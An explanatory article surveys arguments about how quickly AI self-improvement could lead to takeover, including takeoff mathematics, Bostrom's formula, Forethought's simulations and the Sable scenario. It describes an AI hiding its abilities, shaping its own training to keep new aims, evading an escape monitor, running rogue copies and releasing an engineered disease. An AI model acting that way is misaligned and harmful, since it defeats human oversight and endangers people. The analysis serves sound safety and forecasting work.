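# How fast an AI takeover could unfold once a deployed system can change itself

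## Self-modification, takeoff and takeover

Self-modification in AI means that a system changes its own software, training or operation, alone or through the people and tools it works with. Some of this is already routine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Part of that code goes into building later versions of Claude. Researchers disagree about where this leads, and much of the disagreement is about how long people would have to stop a running AI system once it can change itself. Published answers range from hours to decades.

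Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. A system that edits its own instructions and a system that trains a replacement both count as changing themselves, though the edit may take minutes and the training months. "No longer stop it" can refer to one runaway program or to all of civilisation.

### What can change in a running system

A current AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces text. To deploy it, a company loads the weights onto servers with specialised chips, runs many copies in parallel and connects them to users. To turn it into an agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, engineers add ordinary software called a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold gives the model standing instructions, a memory and tools such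 as a web browser, and runs a loop that feeds each result back to the model and asks for the next action. A deployed agent also holds credentials, the passwords and keys that determine what it is allowed to access. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safety assessments should often cover this whole arrangement, because a model that can describe an action in text cannot necessarily perform it.

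A system can change its scaffold, its weights, its deployment or a successor model, and the requirements for each differ greatly.

The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to change, since it consists of text and code, which language models write well. The agent needs permission to write to its own files, a test that shows whether the edited version performs better, and a restart. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. It also notes that scaffold changes can accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer is lost when the session ends. Scaffold changes are typically faster than changes to the model and easier to undo, according to another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

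Rewriting the scaffold can probably improve a system only up to a ceiling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes, without proving it, that each set of weights has a maximum performance that no scaffold can exceed. In its theoretical model, improvement stops once further rewrites lead to nothing new. Below the ceiling, one rewrite can make others possible, so progress may come in jumps. Frozen weights are therefore weak evidence that a system will stay predictable.

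Changing a system's weights is harder than editing its scaffold because it requires training examples or a signal that rewards good outputs, chips to run the training, and the authority to replace the file that the servers use. A customer's agent that reaches a commercial model over the internet can rewrite its own scaffold without changing the model's weights. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fine-tuning or further training an existing model takes between days and months. The gains last longer and apply to more tasks than those from scaffold edits. The system in *SIA* (2026) combines both methods, rewriting its scaffold from one generation to the next and also retraining its weights.

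A successor is a new model that the present one helps to design and train. Building one takes the resources of an AI company: a large stock of chips, a great deal of data, engineers or agents to keep the training running, and someone or something to choose which ideas to try. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that a large training run can currently take three months or more. AI does a growing share of this work under human direction. An OpenAI employee said in September 2026 that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people ask for (Scribner, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026). In mid-2026, no model designed and trained full successors unaided, and Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" in *When AI builds itself*.

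Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI does the work of producing more capable AI, which then does that work better. They disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. Scribner's definition requires that no human guides the process. In *what do people mean by recursive self improvement*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant described a continuum that already includes Anthropic's coding tool, because it writes most of its own code.

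Deployment is the remaining layer, and a system can change it without changing its abilities. It can start more copies, obtain wider permissions or get more computing power. For that it needs credentials, hardware and money, or a person who grants them. Large numbers of copies are already in use, with about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, by the company's figures. Each copy still needs chips, memory and electricity, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of copies is a poor measure of what a system can do, since the copies may lack the local information, tools or permissions that the work requires. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for copies that run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for the system. A rogue deployment would make the system harder to stop without changing its results on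 an ability test.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The classic argument for expecting rapid change comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

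The argument establishes that a better designer can build something better, but not how much better or how much effort the next step takes. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this premise was the most promising place to attack the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

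How quickly a system can improve itself depends heavily on how long each cycle of proposing, testing and adopting an improvement takes. Suppose every cycle makes the system 10% better. After *n* cycles it is 1.1 to the power *n* times as good as it was at the start, so a thousandfold gain takes about 73 cycles. That is 73 days at one cycle a day, but about 18 years at one cycle every three months, which is roughly the length of a large training run.

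If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the system keeps improving, but the product 1.1 × 1.09 × 1.081 × ... approaches a limit of about 2.65. Faster cycles bring the system close to that limit sooner but do not raise it. Chalmers's halving series levels off at about 1.2 times the starting point. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the system reaches a thousand times its starting point after 24 cycles.

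| Gain per cycle, starting at 10% | Cycles to a thousandfold gain | At one cycle a day | At one cycle a week | At one cycle every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each a tenth larger than the last | 24 | 24 days | about 5½ months | 6 years |
| Constant | 73 | 73 days | about 17 months | about 18 years |
| Each a tenth smaller than the last | never (limit about 2.65 times) | – | – | – |

Diminishing returns need not stop growth. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published an example in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. The system keeps improving itself without end, but its growth curve is barely steeper than a straight line. Economists distinguish such cases from a runaway loop using the returns to software research, *r*, which must exceed 1 for the loop to speed up on its own.

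Cycle times need not stay constant either. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI does that research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take four years in total. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and Yudkowsky later disowned the estimate. Cycle times could still shrink in software, but no cycle can be shorter than its slowest step. If each cycle includes a three-month training run, faster programmers do not shorten that run.

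Growth calculations also have to refer to something measurable. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, say in the computing power that a task requires, is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. With hardware growth of this kind, performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved roughly in a straight line, according to research that the philosopher David Thorstad cites against the idea of an intelligence explosion, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper recounts. This shows that hardware can grow explosively while performance improves steadily, though better algorithms may behave differently.

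### Three clocks

Whether people can still stop the system depends on three rates, so even a correct forecast of how fast it improves would not answer the opening question.

The improvement clock measures how long the system takes to become substantially more capable, which depends on cycle time and gain per cycle, as in the table. The control clock measures how long a system needs to gain a hold on computers, money, institutions or people that others cannot break. This depends on what the system can already reach. The response clock measures how long people take to notice that something is wrong, understand how serious it is, agree on what to do and do it. In *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposed to Cybernews that the time engineers need to notice a problem and recognise its severity is a better measure of oversight than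 charts of AI progress.

Self-improvement and loss of human control can proceed quite separately. A system that improves a thousandfold in 73 days on an isolated machine, with no credentials and no way to influence its operators, is no closer to escaping human control, while an agent with broad permissions inside a company could spread unauthorised copies of itself without improving at all. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control of AI agents that do research inside AI companies does not depend on recursive self-improvement, which would add to the risk by leaving people less time to respond.

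Sienicki and Sienicki call it "control lag" when a deployed system changes faster than people can assess the changes and respond adequately. They add that a lag alone does not mean that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a company can hold a new version back until it has caught up. The lag becomes dangerous when consequential changes go live before anyone has assessed them. The volume of activity makes this a practical worry. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected.

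### Takeoff, takeover and the point of no return

Takeoff speed describes how quickly AI improves. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing about its consequences for safety work, define it as the time between the first AI of nearly human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well because safety researchers could study the kind of system that actually posed the danger instead of guessing at it, and the public would have time to become concerned and pay for much more of that work.

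In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over people and resources, and people cannot reverse it. A takeoff does not automatically lead to a takeover. Chalmers points out that the abilities that feed on themselves, such as programming, differ from the ability to take over the world, which grows explosively only to the extent that it rises along with them. Loss of control is a broader term. Pistillo and colleagues define it as either temporary or permanent, and they distinguish a "bounded" form that does serious damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. An agent that breaks out of a test environment for a weekend is a loss of control, but it becomes part of a takeover only if nobody can undo the result.

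The chance to prevent an AI takeover can end well before anything looks like a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people should watch for the point of no return, the day after which they can no longer change the outcome. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and rival developers are about to release their own systems and will not listen to warnings. Even if the takeover then took years, the outcome would already be settled. In another, limited AI systems have become so profitable throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence over the future gradually over several years, rather than on a single day.

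The point of no return also depends on which responses one counts. A company may lose the ability to recall its own system long before governments acting together lose the ability to shut down the data centres it runs on. Any estimate of the date therefore depends on an assumption about what people would be willing to do.

Forecasts often blur these distinctions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz separates the time until AI reaches some ability, until the point of no return and until AIs are visibly in charge. He quotes Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, who feared that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". This warning is about when humanity might lose control and includes no estimate of how long takeoff would last. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction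 and others to mean something as mild as a gradual loss of influence.

There are three main views of how fast a takeover could unfold. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued against the economist Robin Hanson that a system able to improve itself could far surpass human ability and escape human control within hours or weeks. Chan and colleagues find the evidence so far consistent with a slower scenario, in which AI that does most of the work of AI research could compress years of progress into months, and people could lose control during that burst. The slowest view, which is closer to Hanson's, is that chips, factories, data and institutions limit the pace, so the change would take years and any loss of control would be gradual.

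Paul Christiano had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, but in September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The two positions are compatible in principle, because a takeoff that lasts years can still reach its point of no return near the beginning.

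## The view that takeover could take hours to weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for the shortest estimates. They argue that a system that can rewrite the source of its own ability differs in kind from a tool that helps its makers. Such a system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to respond, and that lead could let it, or the project that built it, take control.

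### Seed AI and hard takeoff

Yudkowsky called such a system a "seed AI", defining it in an early mailing list message as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of the available hardware or could develop nanotechnology, which would let it build new hardware quickly. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take about 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement only 10%, and making it friendly to people the last 10%.

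Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard takeoff" of "weeks or hours to superintelligence". He listed the hard takeoff among the assumptions a cautious designer should make, and he also thought it the most likely outcome.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and critics asked why this loop had not already led to explosive progress. In his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered by asking how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they revealed nothing about how they worked. He admitted that he couldn't give the figures. But if much better computers would speed the engineers up only a little, then human thought limits the pace, and human brains do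 not improve with each generation of chips. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would remove that fixed element from the loop.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. Without reinvestment, the total grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. With reinvestment, growth depends on the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total rises exponentially. He argued that self-improvement would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid rise. He thought a gradual takeoff at a speed convenient for people was unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

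The equation alone doesn't support this conclusion. A commenter on the essay pointed out that *m* can have any value, and no particular value separates slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. When another commenter asked how he could then rule out a takeoff of six months, he replied that one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without being able to predict its path. This analogy works only if nothing makes the process especially likely to run on a human timescale. The commenter objected that human timescales probably do matter at the start, since people would do the early work on the AI and build its parts.

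*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how much delays matter. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If about 0.6% of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would face a similar delay, but one that could rewrite its software or rent more servers could reinvest its gains almost at once.

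In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds. These figures leave out any deliberate attempt to stop the AI. He argued that even if most AI designs would need centuries, developers would keep trying others until they found a faster one.

### Evolution, speed and unused hardware

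Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If each advance in intelligence were far harder than the one before, the later step should have taken much longer. Brains also grew only about fourfold over some five million years, so the mental gains did not require exponentially more tissue. He concluded that a designer that grows smarter with every improvement should do far better than natural selection, which has no foresight and works at a constant rate.

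He also argued from the growth of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient neural circuits would have led to smaller brains that did the same work using less energy. Human brains grew instead, which suggests that better "software" made additional "hardware" more valuable. An AI that found better algorithms might likewise gain more from each additional chip.

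One difficulty is that humans may owe much of their success to thresholds that a species crosses only once. Speech and writing let people accumulate knowledge across generations, which could explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that humans had crossed all the important ones, since people cannot copy a skill directly into another mind or rewrite their own brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog account of a later debate, reports Paul Christiano's further objection that evolution was not selecting for technology. Abilities could therefore lie unused until a small change released them, whereas AI companies look for useful abilities all the time. The blogger was convinced that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

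The argument from serial speed concerns how many steps a mind can take one after another. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor can carry out billions of sequential operations in that time. Yudkowsky estimated that physics allows a mind to think at least a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in under 21 hours. Human engineers had been doubling the power of chips about every 18 months, and he saw no reason for engineers a million times faster to keep to that schedule.

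Thinking faster helps less when researchers have to wait for results. Yudkowsky conceded that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close overnight, which suggested to him that thought limits progress in most fields. AI research is now more like astronomy, because its most expensive equipment already runs through the night. Yudkowsky had come to expect more from better algorithms than from faster thinking.

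A hardware overhang is existing computing power that nobody can use well until better software arrives. Yudkowsky's example in *Hard Takeoff* is an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents machines with money it has earned. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it work only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Later improvements also run on the added hardware, so a change that once led nowhere may be enough to produce the next one. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution took millions of years to enlarge the brain several times over, while a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

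### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom combined these arguments in a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system improves fast if a great deal of skilled effort goes into improving it (high optimisation power) or if it is easy to improve (low recalcitrance). Bostrom thought both could happen at about the same time. Optimisation power would grow quickly after the "crossover", when the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Recalcitrance might be low if the project could buy much more hardware, if the system could read fast enough to absorb the contents of the internet quickly, or if one missing insight arrived after all the other parts were in place.

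Suppose a system at level 1 is as good at AI research as the whole team that built it. While the team does the research, effort is 10 units and recalcitrance is 100, so the system gains a tenth of a level each month. At level 1 the system takes over the research, and its effort grows with its ability, supplying 10 units at level 1, 20 at level 2, and so on. If recalcitrance falls to 1 at the same moment, because a large stock of idle chips becomes usable, the system doubles in ability about every two days.

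| What happens at level 1 | Time to reach level 1,000 |
|---|---|
| People keep doing the research, recalcitrance stays at 100 | about 830 years |
| People keep doing the research, recalcitrance falls to 1 | just over 8 years |
| The system takes over, recalcitrance stays at 100 | just under 6 years |
| The system takes over, recalcitrance falls to 1 | 3 weeks |
| The system takes over, recalcitrance falls to 1 but then rises in proportion to ability | just over 8 years |

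The time falls to weeks only if the system drives its own research and recalcitrance is low. If the work gets harder as fast as the system gets more able, the two effects cancel and the system gains a steady ten levels a month.

The formula leaves open how recalcitrance changes as ability grows, and critics disputed Bostrom's reasons for expecting it to be low. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why a system that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers would probably also have bought the cheap hardware by then. Both points fit today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text on very large numbers of chips. Any unused hardware and unread text would also provide only a one-time gain, so recalcitrance should rise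 again once the system has used them up.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff of a few weeks falls between fast and moderate. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People would have to rely on preparations they had already made. In a moderate takeoff, they would have time for some response, but not enough to be confident that it would work.

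He also argued that speed could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*). In the three-week example above, a rival following the same path one week behind would always have a tenth of the leader's ability. At the team's original pace, a week's lead would be worth about a fortieth of one level. Bostrom thought that reaching superintelligence some months before anyone else could be enough for a project to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. Because he expected growth to accelerate after the crossover, he thought the leader might win even if the takeoff was not fast.

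This argument assumes that rivals cannot catch up by copying. Robin Hanson expected that AI projects could easily trade improvements and would find it more profitable to sell them than to keep them secret. Yudkowsky accepted that leads would stay small in that case, but thought it more likely that the returns on self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh such trade.

### The Sable scenario

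Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the argument into a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable, unlike earlier models, has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines in parallel, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of human language.

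| When | What happens | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| First evening | Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 specialised chips | A large stock of chips, which Galvanic supplies |
| During the next 16 hours | Sable develops new ways of thinking, and a safeguard against escape fails to trigger | Self-modification, through memory and reasoning |
| By the next morning | Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but has not done so | Secrecy |
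| After the run | Galvanic trains Sable further on the night's work, which Sable has shaped so that its new aims survive | Self-modification, through its makers' training |
| After its release | Copies of Sable escape and run on outside computers, where they gather money and human helpers | Many copies and secrecy |
| Later | Sable has an engineered disease released, and the survivors come to depend on AI | Many copies, secrecy and access to laboratories |
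| Last | Sable makes itself far more intelligent and people lose everything | Self-modification |

Sable changes overnight without any new weights. Galvanic had trained it not to escape, using about half a dozen techniques that had worked on earlier models. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling, Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up reasoning in something like a different language. One of the techniques should then have raised an alarm, but it no longer detects what it was built to catch.

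The overnight run uses 3.2 million chip-hours. A three-month training run on the same chips would use about 135 times as much, so the sudden gain has to come almost entirely from Sable making better use of abilities it already had. This is the step in the story most open to dispute. An anonymous reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called Sable's parallel scaling technique a plot device to justify the jump in capability, and found it at least as plausible that people would gradually hand AI more economic control because AI was useful.

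A system that never improved itself again after the first night could still take most of the steps that lead to the end of the story. Sable puts off building a more intelligent successor because it cannot reliably ensure that the successor would share its goals. Its night of rapid change therefore begins a longer takeover, which people could in principle interrupt. On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require DNA laboratories to check for dangerous orders, and that better internet security would make it harder for AIs to hide. Both measures would work against hidden copies whether or not those copies could improve themselves.

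### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky's seed AI reads and rewrites its own source code, but the abilities of current models lie in their trained weights. A model can learn very little about how to improve these billions of numbers by reading them. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised this objection in 2008, predicting that a working AI would consist of a small program, already well optimised by people, and a vast collection of learned parameters too complex for the AI to understand.

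Another commenter replied that an AI able to write a better AI does not need to call the result "self". Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also counts writing a successor, designing an entirely new system or earning money for more server time as self-improvement. This answers the objection to recursive self-improvement but somewhat weakens the claim about speed, because a system that can't edit its mind directly has to train a new one and, like Sable, make sure that the new system keeps its goals.

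A cycle that includes a large training run takes months, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI in a hurry would choose faster methods. He compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour, which grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are constantly reinvested. The AI would therefore rewrite its code first, rent existing computers next and build chip factories only if it had to. He also suggested, with some uncertainty, that an AI needing an enormous amount of hardware just to think slowly might be especially dangerous, because a better algorithm would make all of that hardware more productive.

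However, the fast methods must keep producing gains for long enough. The discussion *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient, which can double its efficiency only twice. Yudkowsky expected the ceiling to be far above human ability, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is a reasonable argument about minds in general, but a takeoff within weeks also requires a high ceiling on the improvements that a system can make without a long training run, such as scaffold edits, brief further training and additional copies.

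Christiano objected that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before AI that is great at it, which would give people time to see what was happening. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions do little until they suddenly work; an almost-finished atomic bomb, for example, does not destroy half a city. He also thought gradual progress might go unnoticed, because regulators could keep useful AI off the market and an AI planning to take over could hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

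Progress since then fits Christiano's objection better than Yudkowsky's 2013 prediction. Yudkowsky expected any self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively, with perhaps only a narrow range of steady progress in between. AI now writes most of the code at a company that develops it, and agents edit their own scaffolds, but there has been no explosion. Defenders of the hard takeoff can answer that people still direct this work, so AI is not yet improving itself on its own. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

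One commenter thought that such a late jump might give people years or decades of warning. Another replied that people would be unable to react even to a six-month takeoff, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control all at once.

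## The view that AI research could speed up sharply within months

Other researchers expect a burst of progress lasting months once an AI company has replaced its research staff with AI systems. Thousands or millions of copies of these systems would propose ideas, run experiments and train new models, and each better model would then take over the research. These researchers do not think the burst needs a single program that rewrites itself. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden worked out this argument for the research organisation Forethought. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, turned a similar argument into a dated scenario called *AI 2027*.

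### A research staff made of software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider an AI that can do everything a company's remote researchers do, from choosing questions to training new systems. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could probably have used them afterwards to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, the company would have the equivalent of millions of researchers.

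The first such AI might be much less productive. If it needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The computation needed would fall as the software improved.

In this argument, "software" means everything except the chips: the neural network's design, the training method, the data and the scaffold. Better software lets the same chips run more copies or train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, and guessed that a fully automated research staff might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

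This route avoids the objection that a seed AI could learn little by reading its own weights. An automated researcher can work as human researchers do, by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping what helps. The work happens in the company's own data centres, so the company could in principle slow or stop it. Outsiders would find it harder to monitor. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, and that such rules would quickly become outdated if progress came from better software on the same chips.

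### When the loop speeds up

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. But each gain also enlarges the automated research staff, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers then need three months, four researchers need four and a half, and progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. And if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

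The returns to software research, *r*, put this into a formula. Let *E* be the total research effort to date and *S* the efficiency of the software, both starting at 1. Then

*S* = *E*^*r*

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. By then *S* has doubled, so the same chips run twice as many researchers and effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

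2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software improves at a steady exponential rate. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
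|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | about 70-fold | no finite answer | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | about 11-fold | about 590-fold | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | about 5-fold | about 14-fold | nearly 18 years |

With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under 14 months, so physical limits or the time needed for training runs would have to slow progress before then. With *r* at 1.2, progress also speeds up, but a thousandfold gain takes about two years, and the company would see the pace increase for many months beforehand. With *r* at 0.7, software keeps improving indefinitely, but with fewer doublings each year.

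In the first year, the difference between an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 0.7 is only about a factor of two. The starting pace matters more, because a first doubling of one month instead of four would make every time in the table four times shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example with an *r* of 0.7, the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By their rough comparison, that is about as fast as the leading systems were already improving each year from better software and more chips together. But it would start from an AI that can do all of its makers' research, so the year could be dangerous even though the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

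Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* would be between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, so progress could either speed up or slow down. They also suggested that growth might stay close to a steady exponential, even though an *r* of exactly 1 is unlikely, if governments and companies clamped down whenever progress seemed too fast and relaxed whenever it seemed too slow, as many did with restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

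The formula leaves out the months that a large training run takes. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each software gain to shorten these runs. For example, after a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, developers could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software). Developers could also rely more on scaffolds, prompts and short fine-tuning runs. They accept that these measures may not be enough, and that training time could then hold back the loop even with *r* above 1.

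### Simulating the explosion

The formula does not include how fast the process starts or where it ends. Davidson and Houlden added both in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), then simulated what happens after a company puts a fully automated research staff to work.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
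| Returns to software research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking, but progress would speed up by less because the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same. Five AI researchers asked about this case expected overall progress to go 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so a fivefold speed-up from software alone means software improves ten times as fast. Other methods gave figures of around 15 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI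 systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

The distance to the limits is the least certain of the three. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as many operations as the human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They listed ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as better teaching material, far more data and communication without language. These suggested that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient. Effective computing power had recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

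The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Software has recently been doubling every three months by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days.
2. Each later doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The extra term *p*, about 0.3, reflects the fact that doubling the staff does not double the pace. Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips, so twice as many of them speed up progress by only about 23%.
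3. With each doubling, *r* falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero when software hits its limit.

Because of *p*, progress speeds up much less than in the simple formula. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, instead of 11% less. If *r* starts at 1.2, it also falls to 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of overall AI progress happened within one year, and in about 40% that much happened within four months. About 20% reached ten years of progress within one year. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote mostly incoherent text, and the first version of ChatGPT.

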